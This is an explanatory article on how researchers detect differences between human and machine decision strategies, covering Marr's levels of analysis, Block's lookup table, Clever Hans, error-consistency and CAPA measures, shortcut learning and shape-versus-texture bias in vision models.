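# Human and machine decision strategies: detecting and interpreting the differences

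## What it means for two decision makers to use different strategies

People and trained AI systems now do many of the same tasks, such as naming the objects in photographs, playing board games, choosing between gambles and answering questions in ordinary language. On a fair number of these tasks they score about equally well, but they may use different strategies to do so. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have developed methods for detecting such differences and judging what they mean.

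*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which compares the mistakes of people and image-recognition programs, supplies the basic vocabulary. A *decision maker* is anything, living or artificial, that responds to an input, such as a person, an animal or a program. Its *decision rule* is only the mapping from inputs to responses. Its *strategy* is the procedure, or algorithm, it uses to get from an input to a response. A *learned policy* is a rule for choosing actions that a system has acquired by training, rather than one written by a programmer. Different strategies can yield the same decision rule, and this causes most of the difficulty in the subject.

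### Two ways to sort a list

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the point with two standard sorting programs. Quicksort picks one item as a "pivot", compares every other item with it, puts the smaller items in one pile and the larger items in another, and then sorts each pile the same way. Mergesort splits the list into single items and joins them into longer and longer ordered runs, repeatedly comparing the front items of two runs and taking the smaller. Given the same numbers, both programs always return the same list, so an observer could not tell from any number of outputs which program was running.

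Counting comparisons can distinguish two sorting programs that produce the same output. If Quicksort always takes the first item as its pivot and the input is the numbers 1 to 8, already in order, the first pivot is 1, and seven comparisons put everything else in a single pile. The next pivot is 2, which takes six comparisons, and the total comes to 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28. Mergesort needs only 12 comparisons, with four to make pairs, four to join the pairs into fours, and four to join the fours. If the input is instead 4, 2, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, Quicksort needs fewer comparisons than Mergesort, 13 against 15. The way the count changes from input to input reveals the procedure, while one count alone would prove little, since many procedures might happen to take 13 steps.

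### The level at which strategies differ

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr gave what is still the usual account of where a difference in strategy lies. He illustrated it by describing a supermarket cash register at three levels.

The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds prices instead of multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions define addition. The middle level is how the device represents the numbers and the procedure it uses to add them. The procedure depends on the representation, since adding the rightmost digits first and carrying works with Arabic numerals but not with Roman ones. The bottom level is the physical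 machinery.

A difference in strategy is a difference at the middle level, that of the algorithm, so a difference in materials doesn't establish one. A child who adds column by column, carrying when necessary, may be using the same algorithm as a cash register's transistors, and Marr mentions a program for unbeatable tic-tac-toe that two engineers built out of wooden Tinkertoys. The levels do influence one another, however. Connections are easier to add in a brain than on a circuit board, so procedures that do many things at once suit brains better. This is a reason to suspect that brains and computers will often differ in strategy, but each case needs its own evidence.

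Marr also noted that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when they reach their limits or lack some critical information, so failures might provide such evidence. Marr and a colleague, Tomaso Poggio, gave up their first account of how the brain matches the images from the two eyes because experiments on human perception produced evidence against it. They changed the algorithm but kept their view of what the brain was computing.

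### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine to show that the procedures behind two decision makers' responses can matter even if both would respond alike to every possible input.

Block imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. The number of conversations two parties could type in that time is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers lists all those in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout, and stores the list in the machine. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence. When the questioner replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on to the end of the hour. It answers sensibly whatever anyone types, but Block concludes that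 it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of every apt remark beforehand. Block compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

One objection is that a table of stored answers for open conversation would be too large to build. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. At a hundred sentences an hour, that gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings for a one-hour conversation, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence *is*. That seems right about the concept, but the table's size matters when testing real systems. No actual machine can hold such a table for open conversation, so one that handles inputs nobody foresaw must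 be doing something besides looking up answers. On a short, fixed test, the table would be small, and a machine could be relying on stored answers.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's argument on other grounds, holding that the lookup-table machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This dispute is over the word "intelligence". Whoever is right, the machine and a person in conversation follow different strategies, and a comparison of strategies needs only that weaker claim.

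Block did not think that a difference from human processing is a defect in itself. He imagined Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles as we do, but whose minds turn out to work by quite different mechanisms, as if their designers had made other engineering choices. Calling them unintelligent for that reason would be, in Block's phrase, "crude human chauvinism". The lookup table fails to be intelligent because of the particular kind of process it uses. Showing that a machine's strategy differs from ours therefore does not show that it is worse.

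### Strong equivalence

Psychologists meet the same problem when they build computer models of human thought. Computers do arithmetic in binary, using operations people don't learn in school, so a program that gets every sum right may explain nothing about how people add. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, calls a theory *weakly equivalent* to a person if it accounts only for the person's inputs and outputs. A *strongly equivalent* theory also gives the algorithm the person uses to get from one to the other. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, adds the condition that the two systems share an architecture, meaning the same built-in basic operations. Few comparisons of a person with a machine could fully meet this condition, but it matters because what counts as a single step depends on which basic operations a system has.

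Nobody can read a person's program, but response times can help test for strong equivalence. Pylyshyn describes a 1960s experiment in which Saul Sternberg used them to infer how many comparisons people make. Participants memorised a few letters, then saw one letter and pressed a button to show whether it was in the set. If people check the letters one by one and stop at a match, they should need about half as many checks for a letter in the set as for one that is not, and their response time should rise about half as steeply as the set grows. Sternberg found that it rose equally steeply in both cases. The natural interpretation is that people check the whole set even after they have found the letter, although it does not feel like a search to them.

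The inference depends on the assumption that more steps take more time, and Pylyshyn grants that disagreements about the result persist. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises a more radical doubt. It argues that researchers cannot use response times and verbal reports to decide between rival algorithms unless the algorithms' states correspond to types of brain state, so research on procedures has to go together with research on the brain. Trained networks are easier to study in one way, because researchers can inspect every number inside them, but Geirhos and colleagues remark that this access has not made the networks' behaviour easy to understand.

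### Clever Hans

Quicksort and Mergesort produce the same output for every input. In practice, two decision makers more often agree on every input anyone has tried but differ on others. The classic, well-documented case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin, who had spent years teaching him arithmetic, reading and music. By 1904 Hans was answering questions by tapping a hoof, and he was usually right. Sceptics suspected a trick, but several experienced observers looked for signals and found none. A scientific commission handed the experiments to the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (Skeptical Inquirer, 2013).

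*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes experiments that alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When the horse Hans saw a card with a number on it, he tapped correctly in 98 per cent of 42 trials if the questioner had also seen the card, and in 8 per cent of 49 if the questioner had not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the experimenters repeated the problems knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31.

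The answers were therefore coming from the questioner, and Pfungst went on to find out how Hans was getting them. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89 per cent of trials when he could see the questioner and in 6 per cent when he could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had misled people because the horse could sometimes see round the edge. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head involuntarily jerked up a tiny amount, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could make the horse fail by holding back the movement, and could get any number he liked by making it deliberately.

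When the questioner knew the answer, "tap the sum" and "tap until the head jerks" gave the same number of taps. A trial in which the questioner does not know the answer is a *diagnostic input*, one on which the two candidate strategies give different answers. Machine-learning researchers would call Hans's rule a shortcut, because it worked on the usual questions without any arithmetic. Following it still took considerable skill, since onlookers who did not know what to look for never noticed the movements, and von Osten did not know he was making them. Pfungst quotes a newspaper writer who concluded in September 1904 that von Osten had, in good faith, used a method suited to developing human reason, and that the horse had learned from it to read barely perceptible cues. Hans received bread and carrots for correct taps, and he could earn them just by reading the questioner.

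### How machines acquire a policy

The training of AI systems has the same structure. A *neural network* is a large set of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, a program gives the network example inputs, measures how far its responses are from the desired ones, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights encode a rule that also applies, with varying accuracy, to inputs outside the training set.

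A *reinforcement learner* tries actions and receives a numerical reward, perhaps only a win or a loss at the end of a game, rather than being shown correct answers. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely in similar situations. A *language model* is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on ratings or automatic checks of its own answers. Its policy gives the probability of each possible next word or fragment, given the text so far.

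In the simplest case, training minimises an average over examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the desired response, f(xᵢ) the network's response and ℓ a penalty for the gap between the two responses. The formula doesn't include the steps inside f, so if one setting of the weights computes sums, another stores them, and both respond identically on the training examples, they receive the same score. Similarly, a reward for winning doesn't depend on how the winner chose its moves. The design of the network and the choice of examples make some procedures easier to learn than others, and a language model that learns from worked solutions may write out human-looking steps. Even so, the underlying computation may or may not follow a human procedure.

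Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, found AI models that matched people's scores on 13 of 30 short psychological tasks but approached them in recognisably different ways. Training models directly on measures of how people did a task narrowed this difference on that task more than training them to imitate people's choices, but the advantage largely disappeared on other tasks.

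### What does not count as divergence

A *divergence* is a systematic difference between the strategies a machine and a human use on the same task. Their answers can also differ for other reasons, which an investigator has to rule out.

Two decision makers can use the same strategy and still behave differently because they have different goals, which belong to Marr's top level. Two drivers who plan routes by the same method will take different roads if one wants to save time and the other wants to save fuel. Differences in information can have a similar effect. Pylyshyn imagines a box that sends English words in Morse code as electrical pulses. Two of its signals nearly always appear in the same order, and are reversed only after a particular third signal, because English spelling follows the rule "i before e except after c". If the box sent French words instead, the pattern would disappear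 even though the wiring had not changed.

A difference between two decision makers may also reflect lower skill rather than a different strategy. A tired clerk who makes mistakes in carrying is still adding by the school method. Hans became less accurate towards evening, presumably because the light was failing, but he was still reading the same cue as at noon. A gap in scores may even reflect the test more than the underlying ability, which is the distinction between performance and competence.

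Finally, noise can make the same person answer the same question differently the second time. Pfungst guarded against this by running many trials of each kind and mixing them, so that a period of poor performance would affect both kinds alike. When comparing people with machines, the natural baseline is how well people agree with one another. Geirhos and colleagues found that people agree well beyond chance on which individual images are hard to recognise. Their measure, error consistency, removes the overlap in right and wrong answers expected by chance from two decision makers' accuracies, so that a less accurate machine does not seem unlike people merely because it makes more mistakes.

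## Do humans and machines make the same mistakes?

Two decision makers who each get 80 per cent of a test right may have missed the same questions or different ones. Comparing their mistakes requires only their answers, so researchers can do it with people, animals and commercial AI systems whose inner workings are secret. Error consistency measures how much their mistakes overlap. Researchers have used it mostly in studies of object recognition, to support the claim that people and neural networks recognise things by different procedures. How well it supports that claim depends on arithmetic that is easy to misread and on several assumptions needed to infer strategies from errors.

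### Calculating error consistency

The calculation starts by marking every answer right or wrong. *Observed agreement*, c_obs, is the share of items on which both decision makers are right or both are wrong. (Items that both get right count too, despite the measure's name.) *Chance agreement*, c_exp, is the agreement to expect if each one's errors fell on items without regard to the other's. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

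c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Statisticians call this Cohen's kappa, after Jacob Cohen, who proposed it in 1960 to measure agreement between two raters. A value of 1 means the two always succeed and fail together, 0 means they do so only as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they do so less often than that.

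Suppose A gets 90 per cent of 1,000 items right and B gets 80 per cent, so A makes 100 errors and B makes 200. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to share 20, and chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they actually share 60, then A alone misses 40 items, B alone misses 140, and both are right on the other 760. Observed agreement is then 0.82, and κ is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31.

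| Errors shared | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| 20 | 720 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 60 | 760 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 800 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The bottom row shows the highest κ this pair can reach. A makes only 100 errors, so even if B misses every item that A misses, κ is only about 0.62. κ can reach 1 only if the two decision makers are equally accurate. Unequal accuracy also limits any count of shared mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two language models with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, which would share errors on 0.5 per cent of items by chance and on at most 5 per cent.

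Athreya and Malladi (2026) show in *More Accurate, Less Human* that, for a model compared with a group of people, the formula for κ can be rewritten as 2 Cov(m, p) / (1 − c_exp). Here m records whether the model got each item right, p is the fraction of people who did, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when m and p tend to rise and fall together. So κ measures whether the model tends to make mistakes on the same items as people.

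### People against networks in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues introduced the measure to machine vision by comparing ten people with 16 convolutional neural networks, the dominant design in image recognition at the time. These networks slide small filters across an image and combine the outputs layer by layer. They were all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair, and the networks classified the same images.

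On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both right about 96 per cent of the time, so there were few errors to compare. Most of the evidence therefore came from altered images: 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes, and 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

On the cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between one person and another, but was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. AlexNet, which dates from 2012, scored slightly higher at 0.080, so years of progress in accuracy had not made the networks' errors more like people's. The networks agreed with each other more than people did. The highest value in the study, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

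CORnet-S is a network modelled on the brain, with connections that let it process an image repeatedly. It led a ranking of networks by their resemblance to the primate visual system, yet its consistency with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's. Its consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely used different strategies, and that the networks used similar ones.

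The low figures for people and networks need careful interpretation, though. If the shape counts as the right answer, people averaged about 78 per cent on the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 got 18 per cent. With accuracies that far apart, κ cannot exceed about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half of the possible maximum. Much of the contrast with 0.331 arises because the network was usually wrong and people were usually right. That difference may well come from a difference in strategy, but the accuracies alone already show it.

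The silhouettes make a better test because ResNet-50 got 54 per cent of them right and people about 75 per cent, so κ can reach about 0.55. On silhouettes, the networks with better ImageNet scores made more human-like errors. Differences in accuracy don't limit κ in the comparison of CORnet-S with ResNet-50, since both got 18 per cent of the cue-conflict images right.

### Consistency as copying

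In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein and colleagues (2025) worked out what a given value of κ means and how far to trust it. In their model, one decision maker copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of items and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ equals that fraction. For example, if both are right 80 per cent of the time and the second copies the first on three items in ten, κ would be 0.3.

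When accuracies differ, a correction factor comes in. For right-or-wrong records it reduces to

κ = p_copy × 2a(1 − a) / (1 − c_exp),

where p_copy is the fraction copied and a is the accuracy of the one who supplies the answers. In the example of A and B, a κ of 0.31 means that B copies A on 44 per cent of items, or else that A copies B on 25 per cent. The same number stands for two quite different amounts of overlap, depending on which of them one takes as the reference.

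The factor equals 1 whenever the reference is right exactly half the time, regardless of the other's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that studies comparing people with several networks of different accuracy use images that people get right about half the time. For experiments in general, they suggest an accuracy of about 75 per cent and never more than 90 per cent.

The measure breaks down when one decision maker is always right. Observed agreement and chance agreement then both equal the other's accuracy, so κ is zero. A flawless machine would have zero consistency with everyone, even people who use the same method less carefully. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that the best possible consistency with people on a widely used set of image tests is 0.674, for a classifier with 67 per cent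 accuracy. The maximum falls towards zero as accuracy nears 100 per cent. When κ falls as machines overtake people on a task, part of the fall is therefore due to how κ is calculated.

Most early studies also reported κ without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues calculated one by *bootstrapping*. They drew as many items as the test contained, at random and with repeats allowed, recalculated κ, did this thousands of times, and took the range that held the middle 95 per cent of the results. In simulations, even 400 items left a range of about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap that researchers had been reporting between people and machines. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 items per decision maker.

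They then applied the method to a 2021 benchmark in which 52 networks and several people had classified images with 17 kinds of distortion. The main finding, that people were more consistent with one another than the networks were with people, still held. The ranking of the networks was less certain, because each network's interval overlapped its neighbour's. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain, the intervals were so wide that any of the top ten for error consistency could have been second. Most claims that one vision model errs more like a human than another have been based on far too little data.

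### Does the gap arise late in human vision?

Artificial networks predict the activity of neurons in the primate visual cortex quite well, which is odd if they work differently from human vision. Both could be true if networks resemble the first rapid sweep of human vision and people diverge from them afterwards, when memory and feedback from higher brain areas start to contribute. In that case, people who only glimpse an image and must answer at once should make more machine-like mistakes.

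Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, tested whether humans and machines make the same mistakes. They showed people images for six durations between 8.3 and 267 milliseconds, and followed each image with a burst of visual noise to interrupt further processing. People then had 800 milliseconds to tap one of eight categories on a touchscreen, and each person completed 5,760 trials. Ten neural networks of varied design classified the same images. The analysis relied on images with added noise or blur because clean photographs produced too few errors.

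With only 17 milliseconds of viewing time, people were right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Consistency rose with viewing time rather than peaking at short durations. It was around zero at 8.3 milliseconds, when people could barely see anything, and never exceeded about 0.4, the level that earlier studies had found with longer displays. People were more consistent with each other than with the networks from 17 milliseconds onwards.

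This counts against the idea that late processing causes the gap, though the evidence from the shortest durations is weaker than it may seem. When people are right on 40 per cent of images and a network on 85 per cent, κ cannot exceed about 0.21, so it had to be low at those durations. At 267 milliseconds, people and the better networks were both right on more than 80 per cent of the distorted images, so κ could have been near 0.8, but the gap was still there. The experiment cannot exclude fast feedback within the brain. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann estimate that people had up to 200 milliseconds for it even in these conditions. Only a measure with finer timing, such as recordings of brain activity, could rule it out.

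### Newer models on the same silhouettes

Klein, Brendel and Wichmann were fairly confident that no other network trained purely for performance would reliably make more human-like errors. Results from later in 2026 suggest this claim was too strong, at least for one kind of image. Athreya and Malladi gave 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments to 45 models, including recent commercial systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and compared the models' errors with those of the original ten people.

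Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of them matched the consistency between people (0.489). All four were commercial systems, and the highest was Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 typically reached about three-quarters of the human level.

Greater accuracy explains some of that shortfall. A model that named 95 per cent of the silhouettes, when people named 72 per cent, could not have reached a κ above about 0.24 with them. Accuracy can't explain all of it, since several commercial models were as accurate as the leading models but still erred less like people. The test also used only 80 images, well short of the recommended thousand, and κ between pairs of people ranged widely, from 0.15 to 0.81. The safest reading is that a few current models are about as consistent with people as people are with each other when identifying silhouettes. These results don't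 show whether the same models err like people on noisy or blurred images.

### From different errors to different strategies

The inference that most of these studies draw can be set out as an argument:

1. The person and the machine answered the same items, with the same information and the same standard of correctness.
2. They failed on different items, to a degree that neither their accuracies nor random error can explain.
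3. Whoever uses a given strategy on the same information will find the same items hard.
4. So the person and the machine used different strategies.

The conclusion follows if all three premises hold. Random error causes most of the problems with this argument. For example, a clerk might add by the school method and slip at random on one sum in ten. If the clerk works through the same 1,000 sums on Monday and again on Tuesday, about ten sums will go wrong on both days, as chance predicts. κ will then be close to zero, even though the clerk used the same strategy on both days. If by luck the two days share no errors, observed agreement is 0.80, chance agreement is 0.82, and κ is −0.11.

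Geirhos and colleagues wrote that zero error consistency implies that two decision makers are using different strategies. The clerk example shows that this holds only where errors depend on the items. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann make this requirement explicit. Some items must be harder than others, and if internal noise alone determines which items each decision maker gets wrong, there is no reason to expect consistent errors.

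A simple check is to test each decision maker twice. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports this check for six models that interpret images, using a path-following task whose answer is a sequence of eight colours. κ between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, and when two runs both failed on an image, they gave the identical wrong sequence between 42 and 74 per cent of the time. Those errors are mostly systematic, so a much lower κ between one of these models and a person would be evidence that the two err differently. For a model whose κ with itself is 0.64, however, a κ of 0.5 with a person would already be most of the way to that figure.

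The premise about equal information can also fail. In the study by Wolff and colleagues, a large image-recognition network had a consistency of 0.28 with people, whose consistency with each other was 0.43. When the experimenters blurred the network's input images but left its weights unchanged, its consistency with people rose to 0.37. The blur removed roughly the fine detail that the human eye and early visual system lose in a 200-millisecond glimpse. A good part of the original gap therefore came from the network's input rather than its processing.

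Even when error consistency correctly shows that a network and people have trouble with different images, it does not identify what the network is relying on, which could be texture, the background or something nobody has thought of.

Matching errors also do not show that two systems use the same strategy. Suppose the two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, both use a faulty comparison that treats numbers as text, so that 10 comes before 9 because 1 comes before 9. Both programs then get exactly the same lists wrong, and κ is 1 on any test where they sort some lists correctly and others incorrectly. Their errors match because they share the faulty comparison, even though they sort by different procedures.

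Shared errors can also come from the test items. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann re-examined the undistorted photographs in an earlier data set and found 788 that at least one person had misclassified. At least 74 of these had an ambiguous or faulty label, so a sensible answer could count as wrong. Any two competent decision makers would both "fail" on those images. Removing the problem images only lowered average consistency between people from 0.43 to 0.40, but a test with worse labels could make quite different strategies look alike.

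The value of κ for the same two decision makers can also change with the set of items. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann compared ResNet-50 with a network of a newer design and found a κ of 0.67 on photographs set aside for testing, but 0.0 on photographs from the ImageNet training set. Both sets had more than 1,000 images. There is therefore no single figure for how alike two decision makers are.

Marr remarked that different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. This gives some reason to take a high κ as a sign that humans and machines use similar strategies, provided that the test pushes both to their limits. A low κ can be stronger evidence that their strategies differ, when their accuracies are close, their errors are repeatable and both have the same information.

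### Which wrong answer?

Error consistency records only whether an answer was wrong, which discards a good deal of evidence. If a person mistakes a bear for a dog and a network mistakes it for an oven, the measure counts that as agreement. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a version for language models that avoids this, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

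CAPA has the same form as κ but calculates both of its terms differently. On a multiple-choice question, a language model gives each option a probability. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds the products. The sum is the chance that the models would pick the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. This also takes confidence into account. If one model splits its probability 49% to 51% between two options and the other splits it 51% to 49%, the models are nearly identical even though their top answers differ.

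Chance agreement has to change as well, since two models that are both wrong need not choose the same wrong option. CAPA assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If every question has n options, and the models give the correct one average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, then

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1).

Suppose the 1,000 items in the example of A and B are four-option questions, and each decision maker puts all its probability on one answer. Chance agreement is then 0.72 + 0.02 / 3, or about 0.727. CAPA is about 0.34 if A and B give the same wrong answer on all 60 of their shared errors, and about 0.20 if they do so on only 20. Ordinary error consistency is 0.31 in both cases. With two options and no probabilities, the two measures are equal because there is only one possible wrong answer. CAPA could also be used for comparisons with people,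 since a person's answer can count as a probability of 1 on the chosen option.

Goel and colleagues compared the mistakes of 130 language models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers, so that models descended from one another would not distort the result. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models further trained to follow instructions, and changing the architecture did not seem to be enough to remove it.

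*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. More accurate models agreed more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. This suggests a common origin, or at least a great deal of shared training material, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

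Neither study included people, so we cannot tell whether language models, as they converge on each other, are moving towards human errors or away from them. The convergence does match a 2020 finding that networks of very different designs agreed with one another more than people did. Such overlap matters when one model checks another's work, but models can make fewer shared mistakes without becoming more independent. When Gorbett and colleagues judged claims by reading models' internal activity, pairs of models both accepted 9 per cent of false claims, compared with 13 per cent when using their written answers. This improvement came entirely from greater accuracy, as the correlation between the models' errors did not fall.

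## Shortcuts, and tests built to expose them

Error patterns alone do not reveal what a machine relies on, so researchers also build diagnostic inputs, as Pfungst did for Hans. They usually look for a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training or test examples without capturing what the task's designers wanted.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use the location of the white patch rather than its shape. Location gave the right answer for every training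 picture, so those pictures contained no evidence that shape was the intended cue.

A shortcut differs from other faulty rules in where it fails. A network that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel fails even on the training pictures. A network that *overfits* gets the training pictures right but fails on new pictures of the same kind. A shortcut works on new pictures of the same kind too, and fails only when circumstances change. Shortcuts are therefore easy to miss, because the test set in machine learning is usually drawn at random from the same collection of examples as the training set.

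A rule can also be unfamiliar without being a shortcut. A network that counted the corners of each outline would tell stars from moons at any size and in any position, although people don't do it that way. Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what its users want from it. If every star a machine was ever shown were at the top right, the location rule would work well. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human judgement rather than match it.

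Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that, like Hans, took a shortcut. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, which was puzzling because rats have poor colour vision, but they were smelling the paint.

### The recipe

An experimenter builds a diagnostic input by taking two rules that agree on ordinary cases and finding a case where they disagree, then sees which answer the learner gives. In the stars and moons example, at least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by location, by shape, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

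| Test picture | Location rule | White-pixel rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, usual place and size | star | star | star |
| Star in a moon's place | moon | star | star |
| Star shrunk to a moon's size | star | moon | star |
| Shrunken star in a moon's place | moon | moon | star |

Moving the star shows whether the network relies on location, and shrinking it distinguishes a network that uses shape from one that counts pixels. Moving and shrinking the star at once tests the shape rule against the other two rules together, but if the network answers "moon", the experimenter can't tell whether it used location or pixel count.

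A test is most informative when a rival strategy would produce one particular wrong answer. For example, a program that recognises a rabbit can give the usual number of ears without looking at them. *CounterCount* (Gavrikov, Ghanem and Eldesokey, 2026) paired ordinary images with altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. People counted correctly in 98.9 per cent of the ordinary images and 97.5 per cent of the altered ones. Sixteen *vision-language models*, which answer written questions about images, averaged 91.6 per cent on the ordinary images and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, and most of their errors gave the usual number. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models counted the legs correctly for only 2.12 per cent of animals with an extra leg, and 94 per cent of their wrong answers gave the normal count. Models that were merely bad at counting would have made errors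 in both directions, so these errors point to recall of the usual number.

### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known test of this kind combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. On ordinary photographs, a rule based on shape and a rule based on texture nearly always agree, because cat-shaped things usually have cat fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two rules with a program that repaints one image in the style of another, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They also tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which networks did much worse than people. But the networks had not been trained on such sparse pictures, so they might have done worse because the pictures were unfamiliar. This was less of a concern with the repainted images, which looked more like photographs.

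These were the 1,280 cue-conflict images that researchers later used to compare errors. The experimenters made them from pictures of objects and textures that all four of their networks could classify correctly. They told people that there was no right or wrong answer. If n_s is the number of answers that name the shape and n_t the number that name the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

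Shape bias is the percentage of answers that name the shape, counting only answers that name either the shape or the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, 17.2 for VGG-16, 31.2 for GoogLeNet and 42.9 for AlexNet.

The training photographs help to explain the networks' low scores. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain an object's outline. The correct label was still among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, so ImageNet offered a shortcut that didn't require recognising outlines. The experimenters also repainted the whole collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that surfaces no longer predicted the labels. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81 per cent, so the same design could learn to favour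 either surfaces or shapes, depending on its training images.

Later models mostly fall between ResNet-50 and people in shape bias. A very large vision network reached 87 per cent in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues found that the vision-language models of the time had a shape bias of between 53 and 74 per cent on multiple-choice questions. By changing only the wording of the prompt, they could move the figure as low as 49 or as high as 72 per cent. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models that learn to generate images lean much more towards shape than traditional networks. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision networks still favoured texture, but adding language guidance to their training moved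 them towards shape.

### Does preferring texture mean relying on it?

Shape bias measures which cue a network follows when two cues conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can differ from the cue the network relies on in ordinary photographs. Similarly, a driver follows a police officer's signals when they contradict the traffic lights, but relies on the lights the rest of the time.

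They also criticised the images and the procedure. The "texture" cue also included colours and pieces of outline carried over by the repainting. The repainting covered the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the picture than shape did. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

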